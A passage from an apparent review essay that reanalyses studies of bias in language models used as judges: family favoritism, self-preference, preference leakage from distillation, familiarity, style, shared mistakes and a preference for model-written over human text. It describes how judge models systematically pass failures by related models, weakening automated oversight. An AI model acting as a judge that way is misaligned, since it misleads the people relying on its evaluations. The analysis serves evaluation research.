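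The study counts only mistakes in the author's favor. Among the criteria that an author's answers really fail, it finds the share that the judge marks as met, which can be called the false-pass rate. The family ratio is then

(average false-pass rate for relatives) ÷ (average false-pass rate for unrelated authors)

A ratio of 1 means no favoritism, and a ratio of 2 means that the judge misses failures by models of its own family twice as often as failures by other models. The ratio doesn't show how common these mistakes are, because an increase in the miss rate from 1% to 2% and an increase from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2.

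GPT-5's published family ratio on code is 11.91, the highest in the study. Its only relative there is GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 11.91 appears too high for that model. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own code that had failed tests and an average of 1.9% of such code from unrelated models, a ratio of 20.15. In a separate one-on-one comparison, GPT-5's false-pass rate for its own code was 5.49 times its rate for GPT-oss-120B's code. Dividing 20.15 by 5.49 gives a ratio of 3.67 for GPT-oss-120B alone.

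The published family ratio of 11.91 is the average of 20.15 and 3.67, so it seems to include GPT-5's own answers, although the paper defines it as excluding them. Counting only its relative GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5 passed about 7% of failed tests, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. That difference of about five percentage points is clear, but much smaller than a ratio of 12 suggests.

The same correction applies to the other ratios if the study averaged them the same way. The table's columns for relatives alone use this correction, so they are estimates.

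| Judge | Code, published | Code, relatives alone | Medical, published | Medical, relatives alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 3.7 | 1.37 | 1.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.95 | 11.9 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.20 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.0 |
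| Gemma 3 27B | 1.04 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.1 |

On IFEval, most published family ratios were close to 1, and few differed significantly from 1. On HealthBench, the Llama and Claude judges were less likely to overlook a related model's failures than an unrelated model's. So the same judge can favor related models on code and judge them more strictly in medical conversations.

The code ratios still reflect both favoritism and how hard a failure is to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges as a group graded inaccurately, compared with 19% for the smallest Gemma model. A strong model's bugs are subtle, so GPT-oss-120B may pass GPT-5's faulty code because any judge would struggle to find the bugs. Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio for its own code stayed above 7 in three of four difficulty bands. They ran this check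 only for judges grading their own output, so it doesn't show whether favoritism toward related models also persists.

### A column comparison for the medical answers

Pombal and colleagues publish enough HealthBench data to make the column comparison. They list how far each judge's average score for each author model, out of 100, departs from the reference, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. For each author, one can compare the departures of related judges, excluding the author itself, with those of unrelated judges. Errors in the reference cancel out because the reference is the same for every judge of a given author.

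Averaged over each family's authors, related judges scored Gemma 3.4 points higher than unrelated judges did, GPT 1.7 points higher and Claude 0.4 points higher. They scored Qwen 0.2 points lower and Llama 1.6 points lower. These are simple averages without error margins, so the values near zero should count as no effect.

Even the positive values depend on a few judges. The smallest Gemma model scored the two larger Gemma models about 9 and 7 points higher than unrelated judges did, while the larger Gemma judges showed much less favoritism. The GPT result comes mostly from GPT-oss-120B's scores for GPT-5, which look generous only because the weaker judges in the study gave GPT-5 much lower scores. Both Claude judges scored GPT-5 higher than GPT-oss-120B did.

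More reasoning did not remove the bias. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy as a judge rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% when Pombal and colleagues set its reasoning effort explicitly, at levels from low to high. Its published family ratio also rose, from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because the ratio is divided by the false-pass rate for models from other families, which is smaller for a more accurate judge. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that more reasoning will reduce a judge's bias toward its own family.

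### Relatives that miss the same errors

Results from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skill in 30 languages, suggest that models in some families tend to miss the same errors, which would lead a judge to accept some of a relative's mistakes. Linguists wrote sentences to trick models into misjudging their grammar and kept only those that fooled at least two of five models, which included Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

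Other models from some of those families also did worse. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 scored low although the linguists had never consulted them. Burkert and colleagues re-scored every model on sentences that had qualified without help from a given family. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Google's gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, though each company also had a model among the five. A Grok judge checking another Grok model's grammar would therefore probably miss some errors, while an OpenAI judge would have less of this problem.

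### Why the studies disagree about Llama

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family favoritism in Llama, while Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 points. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Llama's lift is the lowest of the four, and its interval starts at 0.7 points. In the repeat with smaller judges, the lift was 3.1 points and the interval started at zero. An effect this small could easily disappear in a study where most scores fall between 0.90 and 1.0.

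The format probably matters too, since Awuni and colleagues made judges choose between two answers, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues had them give scores. Pombal and colleagues compared formats and found that judges favored their own text significantly more in pairwise choices than in scoring or checklists. They tested only open models and only preference for a judge's own text, but the result suggests that format may also affect family preference.

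The two methods also use different baselines. The formula based on human grades has no term for the model that wrote the answer, so if judges from every company rate Llama's answers lower than people do, Llama's family estimate falls even when Llama judges favor related models. A column comparison cancels this shared bias. But it compares Llama judges only with Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges, and a different panel could give a different lift. Spiliopoulou and colleagues released their data, so running a column comparison on their nine judges would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

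The two studies also used different versions, Llama 3 in one and Llama 3.1 in the other. Llama 4 judges were easier on related models in code and harder on them in medical conversations. Llama models seem to have a weak preference at most, and whether they favor or disfavor relatives depends on the task.

### Where a few points matter

The judges in the two best-controlled studies date from 2024 or earlier. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected their judgments in November 2024, and Awuni and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested models from 2024. The newest judges tested by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models, date from 2025, and both families now have newer members. The three studies therefore give little direct evidence about current judges. Because results differed between Llama versions and between tasks, the old values may not apply to current judges.

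When forced to choose between open-ended answers, judges from four open model families appear to favor their own family by about 3 to 8 percentage points. For medical answers graded by checklist, the column comparison puts the effect between a 1.6-point penalty and a 3.4-point bonus out of 100. GPT judges overlook failures in code by related models several times as often as in code by unrelated models, though this is partly because the related models' failures are harder to spot. In ordinary scoring, GPT and Claude judges from 2024 or earlier gave related models a bonus, and Llama and Mistral judges did not.

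A lift of that size matters most in close contests. Awuni and colleagues found that their 6.7 points exceeded eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the AlpacaEval top ten. The lift and the gaps are not the same quantity, so this doesn't mean that favoritism produced the ranking, but a leaderboard with one judge can't settle the order of neighbors when the judge is related to one of them.

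A mixed panel reduces the risk only if no judge dominates it. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested how seven models respond to prompts that involve risks to children. Three judges grade each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the final score is a weighted average of their grades, with weights of 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A response fails if it scores 1.7 or above.

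With these weights, the Claude judge nearly decides the result alone. If it gives a 2, the total is at least 1.4 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.7, and the response fails whatever scores the other two judges give. If it gives a 1, the response fails only when GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or gives a 3 while Gemini gives a 5. The Claude judge also grades its own responses and those of a related model, Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest failure rate at 2.3%. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 58.0%.

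Favoritism is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human labels, and on a held-out set the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also failed on more than 30% of prompts, far more than Claude Fable 5. But if a Claude model and a rival were only two or three points apart, readers could not tell from the weighted score which was safer and would need the failure rates under each judge.

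## Favoritism by closeness of descent, and what carries it

If descent causes favoritism, a judge should favor close relatives more than distant ones. This is hard to check in commercial model families because outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model on. Li and colleagues therefore created their own related models. They sampled 30,000 prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer them. Then they fine-tuned three copies of one base model, each on the answers from one of these teachers, so that the three students differed only in their teacher. They did this separately with the pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, since instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from some other developer's outputs.

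The teachers then became the judges. Two students answered the questions in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and each student's teacher picked the better answers.

### The leakage score

Take students A and B, taught by a and b. Let W(A, a) be A's win rate against B when A's own teacher judges, W(A, b) its win rate when B's teacher judges, and M(A) the mean of the two. With the same quantities for B, the preference leakage score is

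score = ½ · [ (W(A, a) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, b) − M(B)) / M(B) ]

If each student wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, each student's mean win rate is 50%, each fraction is (60 − 50) / 50, and the score is 20%. If the two judges gave identical verdicts, the score would be zero even if one student won nearly every comparison.

This score is the earlier column comparison in different units, so a student gains nothing just by writing better answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student of GPT-4o won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini, a gap of 18.3 points and a score of 18.4%. The gap and the score are nearly equal when a contest is close and has no ties, but the score is higher than the gap when one student is much stronger. For students that win 80% and 20% of the time on average, the same 18.3-point gap would give a score of almost 29%.

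The table gives the score, averaged over the two benchmarks, for every pair of teachers. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later round.

| Teachers, also the judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
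| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The six scores that involve Gemini average 19.4%, and the other six average 3.5%, nearly all of which comes from GPT-4o with Claude. Each score covers two judges, so it can't show which of them is partial. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions and measured each judge against the majority verdict. Gemini was the most biased toward its students and Llama the least. A hundred questions is a small sample, but the ranking is consistent with the table.

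The near-zero leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favors its own student, or that each judge likes both students' writing and so has as much reason to favor the other's student as its own.

### Does the bias fade with distance?

Li and colleagues varied how closely the judges and students were related, keeping GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the original sources and Mistral as the student. For the inherited relation, they trained fresh copies of Mistral on the first Mistral students' answers to prompts, which made the judges, in effect, the new students' grandparents. For the family relation, they kept the original students and replaced the judges with other GPT and Gemini models.

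| Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| The teachers' teachers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| The teachers' teachers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Average favoritism falls as the models become less closely related, but this result comes from one pair of students, whose teachers had the highest score of any pair in the previous table. If the experiment had used GPT-4o and Llama instead, there would have been almost no favoritism to lose.

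The order of teachers and grandparents isn't stable either. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the grandparents were more biased than the teachers, and only on Arena-Hard were the teachers more biased. Rewording the judges' prompt moved the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, a larger shift than the difference between the teacher and grandparent averages. The defensible finding is that a second round of copying preserved most of the bias.

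The drop from teachers to other family members is large on both benchmarks and harder to dismiss. But the judges at the bottom of the table are also weaker models, and a noisy judge produces a small score whatever its preferences. If a judge that would otherwise split 60 to 40 picks at random in half of the comparisons, it splits 55 to 45, and its score falls from 20% to 10%. One way to test this would be to train students on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro and have those two models judge them. If the scores stayed near 3%, the drop in the last row would reflect the judges' noise rather than their distance from the teacher.

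The same-series score of 8.9% corresponds to an interaction of about 4.5 points. This is close to an independent measurement by Awuni and colleagues, who found an average lift among four open families that corresponds to about 5 points.

### Dose and method

Li and colleagues also diluted the teacher's text with answers written by people or by assorted other models. The teacher's share was 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of a fixed total of 30,000 answers. The score rose with the teacher's share, and there was no clear threshold below which it vanished.

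How the student learns seems to matter more. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. In a second version, the student first trained on human-written answers. The teacher then picked the better of two answers to each prompt, and the student trained on those picks with direct preference optimization. The score was 5.2%. In a third version, the student saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt but did not train on them, and the score was −2.7%.

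So most of the bias seems to come from training on text the teacher wrote, and little from training on its ratings of other text. If that holds generally, the math solutions that GPT-4o wrote for Tülu 3 contribute more to GPT judges' bias toward that model than GPT-4o's ratings do. However, preference training may have changed the student less than fine-tuning did, and the published scores don't separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount.

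Smaller students generally showed more leakage. Among Llama 3 students, the leakage score fell from 26.8% with 1 billion weights to 23.4% with 8 billion, although in the Qwen 2.5 series it was highest at 3 billion, not at the smallest size. Li and colleagues suspect that a small student can learn little from its teacher beyond features that recur in every answer, such as layout. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming, where judgments can depend more on taste.

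### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 examine this question in current models, with mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and all eight showed this bias.

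That confirms favoritism in the closest relation, a model judging itself. It provides little evidence about more distant relations, because all three of the study's measures concern how a judge treats its own answers. The seven comparison judges include the sibling of the model that wrote the answers, so if siblings favor each other, 1.22 is an underestimate.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested whether judges favor models from their own family or models trained on data from their own family. They fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on advice that Claude Sonnet 5 had written for dental hygiene students. Five judges, including a larger Granite, a larger Qwen and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then scored the answers. No judge met the study's criterion for either kind of favoritism. On correctness, the Granite judge scored the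 fine-tuned Qwen model 0.006 higher than the fine-tuned Granite model on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Qwen judge scored the Granite model 0.036 higher.

The shared-weights result is a real but small counterexample. The training-data result is weaker evidence. Every student had learned from Claude, so DeShong and colleagues could only check whether the Claude judge favored students more as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 3,800. When scoring correctness and completeness, all five judges also saw a Claude-written reference answer, which would push any of them toward Claude-like advice. The local judges also gave many perfect scores, which left little room for favoritism to raise a score.

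### Do judges recognize their relatives?

The simplest explanation for favoritism is that a model acting as judge recognizes its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They asked each model which of two summaries it had written and, separately, which was better. When GPT-4's summary was paired with one by a person or either of the other models, GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time.

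They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 training articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and across all the versions they trained, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition. To check that the training wasn't responsible, they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line.

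This last result could also arise without self-recognition. If a model's own summaries tend to be longer, training it to pick the longer summary will make it pick its own, whether it is asked which one it wrote or which one is better. Any other feature that distinguishes its text would also move both measures together. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove a cause. They also tested the effect of labels. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the labels, choosing the summary labeled as theirs. Swapping made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2. However, the labels told the judge who wrote each summary, which unlabeled text does not do directly.

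Self-recognition looks much less promising as an explanation for favoritism toward relatives. GPT-4 told its own summaries apart from those of GPT-3.5, a relative, at least as easily as from those of Llama 2. If self-recognition explained family favoritism, GPT-4 should have mistaken GPT-3.5's summaries for its own more often than Llama 2's.

Li and colleagues tested whether teacher models could recognize their own students' answers. When shown one answer and asked whether their student had written it, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 41.8%. When asked to pick their student's answer from a pair, they were right 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8% of the time. Li and colleagues describe these figures as close to guessing, but Llama's 29.8% is well below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that it fairly consistently mistook the other student's answer for its own student's.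 The accuracies also don't follow the biases, since Gemini, the most biased judge, was worse than GPT-4o at picking its student's answer from a pair.

The students' answers do contain traces of their teachers. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small older language model, to sort answers by student, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites earlier work that also found students often keep identifiable traces of a teacher, even one whose weights are secret. A judge could respond to such traces without being able to name their source, so a judge that fails a recognition test may still recognize them in some hidden way. But the failure does make recognition an odd explanation to rely on.

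In a test of current models, Ansari and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, and the judges' preference for their own answers shrank slightly, by 0.094 places. If that preference depended on knowing the author, it should have grown.

### Familiar wording

Training on a teacher's text makes a student assign higher probability to the teacher's words, so the student's answers should also look probable to the teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) used a judge from another model family to test how closely a student comes to resemble its teacher. A small Llama model saw one answer from a Qwen teacher and one from a Qwen student and had to pick the teacher's. Counting only cases in which it picked the same answer in both orders, it beat chance by 15.8 percentage points before the student learned from the teacher's outputs and by 8.1 points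 afterward.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer text they find probable, whoever wrote it. They measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the judge-side likelihood, so lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the judge. The three-token text from the earlier example, with a likelihood of −1.07, has a perplexity of about 2.9. They used 33,000 public conversations in which a user had compared answers from two models.

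They first measured bias toward a judge's own answers, as

(share of its human-preferred answers that the judge also prefers) − (share of its rivals' human-preferred answers that the judge also prefers)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the rival's, for a bias of 0.520. This probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so it rarely lost, and some of its losses must have been near-ties that a single user's vote happened to settle in the rival's favor.

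Wataoka and colleagues then tested familiarity by sorting pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and comparing the judge's choices with people's within each group. Four of the six open judges favored the more familiar answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers added later. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, two weak early chatbots. At the same perplexity difference, the other four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other answers.

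If that is right, a model's preference for its own text is the extreme case of a preference for familiar text, and family favoritism is a weaker form of the same preference. Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, or on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to compute perplexity for those models.

Awuni and colleagues ran the corresponding test for families by adding to their regression the difference between the likelihoods the judge assigns to the two answers. The coefficient for relatedness fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. When two answers are otherwise equal, this lowers a relative's estimated chance of winning from about 57% to about 53%. The remaining 3-point advantage over an even chance is small but statistically significant (p = 0.006).

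Familiarity could cause more or less than 61% of family favoritism. In this type of regression, adding any strong predictor can change the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. The 61% would be too high if something else, such as a shared belief about the right answer, made a relative's text both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. It could be too low because Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity imperfectly, computing likelihood only on the first 400 characters of each answer. Familiarity could therefore also account for part of the remaining favoritism.

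Awuni and colleagues point out that an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed. An easier check is to compute the probability that Llama 3.3 assigns to the answers by Li and colleagues' three sets of students, which anyone could do because the model has open weights. If Wataoka and colleagues' explanation is right, Llama should assign about the same probability to answers from GPT-4o's students as to answers from its own students, since the leakage score for that pair is near zero.

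### Style and format

Familiarity is a single number for a whole text, so it can't show which features of the text matter. To find out, Li and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' answers before judging, with instructions to keep the meaning but remove the style, the format or the wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced the retired Gemini 1.5 as a judge in this test.

| Answers judged | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
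|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini and cut it by about a quarter for Llama and Gemini. The three reductions for GPT and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the 17.5 that could be removed. The categories therefore overlap, and a rewrite aimed at one feature must have changed the others too.

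Part of the drop may come from rewriting itself, because every answer that passes through Qwen3 picks up some of Qwen3's habits, which makes any two students' answers more alike. The published results don't include a control rewrite meant to change nothing, which would show how far the score falls for that reason alone. The wording rewrite comes closest, and it lowered the score by 6.3 points for the GPT and Gemini pair and by only 0.6 for the Llama and Gemini pair. Measured against the wording rewrite, style and format still account for 1 to 4 points in both pairs.

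A second experiment in the same paper suggests, by contrast, that surface style doesn't carry most of the bias. Li and colleagues collected pairs with human verdicts in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna, trained on the output of GPT-4 or its relatives. They had GPT-4 judge the pairs and measured error as how often it wrongly favored the related answer minus how often it wrongly favored the other one. Paraphrasing the texts before judging raised this error slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7. A warning in the prompt about bias didn't help either, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the error only to 15.6. Adjusting each verdict by the bias measured on similar held-out cases worked best, cutting the error to 7.3. If surface style carried most of the bias, paraphrasing should have helped more. The paraphrases may have kept the layout, but the paper's description doesn't settle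 that.

Other work supports a role for style without isolating it. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training data influence how strongly a judge prefers its own text. Wataoka and colleagues examined individual cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with people, and often found that the answers differed in manner rather than correctness. Asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The two models are related but differed in their policy on stating such limitations, so relatives can differ in style.

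For a difference in style to produce favoritism, judges must also care about it. Even if all of BERT's mistakes in sorting answers by student had been mix-ups between the GPT-4o and Llama students, it would still have told those two apart about 74% of the time, assuming equal numbers of answers from each student. The two students therefore wrote recognizably different answers, yet their teachers showed almost no favoritism between them.

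### Agreement in the answers

A judge can also favor a text because it agrees with what the text claims. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes. They needed a measure of functional similarity that doesn't rise merely because two models are both good, since two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions by chance. They call theirs chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, and define it for multiple-choice questions as

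CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products over the options, then average over all questions. If one model gives the options 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the agreement on that question is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. The term c_exp is the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct option, which spread their remaining probability evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones:

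c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose that two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and always answer with full confidence. Independent models with this accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of the questions. If these two are both right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12, they agree on 81 questions. CAPA is then (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. If they had chosen the same wrong option on only 4, CAPA would be 0.31. An older measure, which uses only whether each model was right or wrong, gives 0.50 in both cases. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means that they agree less often.

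Goel and colleagues had 39 models each answer 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They measured accuracy and similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, and a model's score with each judge was the share of its answers that judge marked right.

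Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. The pattern also held for models outside the judge's family.

A correlation of 0.84 partly reflects the row error, since it compares different models under one judge. Weak models make many mistakes that a strong judge doesn't share, so they are less similar to it and also deserve lower scores. Goel and colleagues therefore held accuracy constant, which reduced the correlations to between 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma judges. All nine stayed significant. Similarity generally mattered less for the larger judges. Among the Qwen judges, the weight on accuracy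 doubled from 0.51 for the smallest to 1.04 for the largest, while the weight on similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.47.

Even the adjusted correlations may partly reflect answer quality. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect guide to the quality of free-text answers, and the differences in quality it misses can be wrongly attributed to similarity. Because all nine judges marked the same models, the data could support a cleaner test of whether each model got its highest marks from the judges most similar to it. Comparing marks for the same model would remove the effect of its general quality altogether. Goel and colleagues claim only a correlation, since showing a cause would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do well.

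A tendency to pass shared mistakes, unlike the effect of style, should be strongest on questions with right answers, but Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics. The two groups were probably measuring different biases. Students taught by different models may have similar knowledge, because most of it comes from their common base model. That would leave their judges little to disagree about except style.

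Wording and agreement are harder to separate. A model gives high probability to the claims it would make as well as the phrasing it would use. Some of the 61% that Awuni and colleagues attribute statistically to likelihood may therefore come from shared beliefs. Their study can't show how much, because it recorded the judges' preferences on open-ended prompts, where few answers are simply wrong.

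### What this implies for models from different developers

If favoritism came only from self-recognition, a model acting as judge would favor another developer's model only when it mistook that model's text for its own.

The other three explanations all predict favoritism between models from different developers, but under different conditions. If familiar wording is the cause, a judge should favor any model whose text it finds probable, whether because their pretraining text overlaps or because one company distilled another's model. Style and format should matter most between a teacher and its students, even if the students' weights came from another developer, which would explain why a GPT judge might favor Vicuna. Agreement in answers requires only that the models make similar mistakes, which can happen without any contact between developers. This last explanation has the most direct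 evidence for unrelated models, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

These explanations can predict that different judges will favor the same model. DeepSeek made its R1-distilled Llama by training Meta's weights on R1's outputs. If favoritism comes from shared style, a DeepSeek judge should favor this model more than a Llama judge does. If it comes from inherited mistakes, the Llama judge might favor it more, at least on questions where distillation did not change the base model's knowledge. A column comparison with both judges, run once on essays and once on factual questions, could show which explanation is right.

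## The taste for model-written text that all developers' models share

A model acting as a judge can favor text from an unrelated model because of familiar wording and shared mistakes. If most models write alike, a judge from one company would prefer almost any model's text to a person's, including text from other companies' models.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model wrote a description of every item, then chose between the human description and a model's, with each pair shown in both orders.

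The selector was prompted to choose between items rather than texts, by recommending a product, picking a paper for a literature review or recommending a film to buy. Both descriptions were of the same item, so a consistent preference could only come from the writing or the details included.

The writing models received different source material for each type of text. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and every writing model used that list. For papers, the models got the full text without the abstract, plus a word limit, because their abstracts otherwise ran to two or three times the length of human ones. For films, they got only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory.

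Models might prefer model-written descriptions because they are better. As a check, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The model-written texts they saw were all by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the model-written description.

| Text | People | Models | Gap in points |
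|---|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap is huge for products, modest for papers, and for films it depends on which model wrote the summary.

The smaller gaps may be somewhat overstated because of how people's undecided answers were counted. People could say they had no preference, and the first draft, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), included those answers in the total. For GPT-4's abstracts, people chose the model's text 167 times and the human text 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The draft reports 60%, which is 167 out of all 279 answers. Leaving out the undecided answers gives 65%. The models' shares leave out invalid answers. The final paper's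 figure for people is 61%, so it probably uses the same rule, which would account for a few points of the 17-point gap.

The draft also tested small models as selectors. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones only 52 to 56% of the time, while the 14- and 72-billion-weight versions did so 71 to 86% of the time. The small model may not share the larger models' taste, or it may be too weak to compare the descriptions well, since it picked the first product listed 68% of the time.

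### A dispute about what the gap means

Yu (2025) raised three objections in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. The selectors never learned who wrote a text, so they may be responding to surface style rather than discriminating against people. Human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for model text may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

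Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that most of the human texts were not amateur work, since sellers often hire professionals and academics work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that the selectors might be reacting to style, a kind of halo effect, but argued that style is poor evidence that a product is better. On efficiency, they replied that they define the bias as the excess over human preference. Without human readers as the standard, "effective" would only mean effective on other models, which is the risk they set out to study.

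The reply is convincing on the definition, but the human standard still depends on six people per kind of item. Laurito and colleagues treat human choices as a rough upper limit on how much style can legitimately reveal about quality. That is reasonable for a secondhand lamp but less so for a paper, because a careful reader may learn something about the rest of a paper from the clarity of its abstract. The product result is the strongest evidence for a bias, because people leaned the opposite way from the models when choosing products.

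### Does the writer's own model like its text most?

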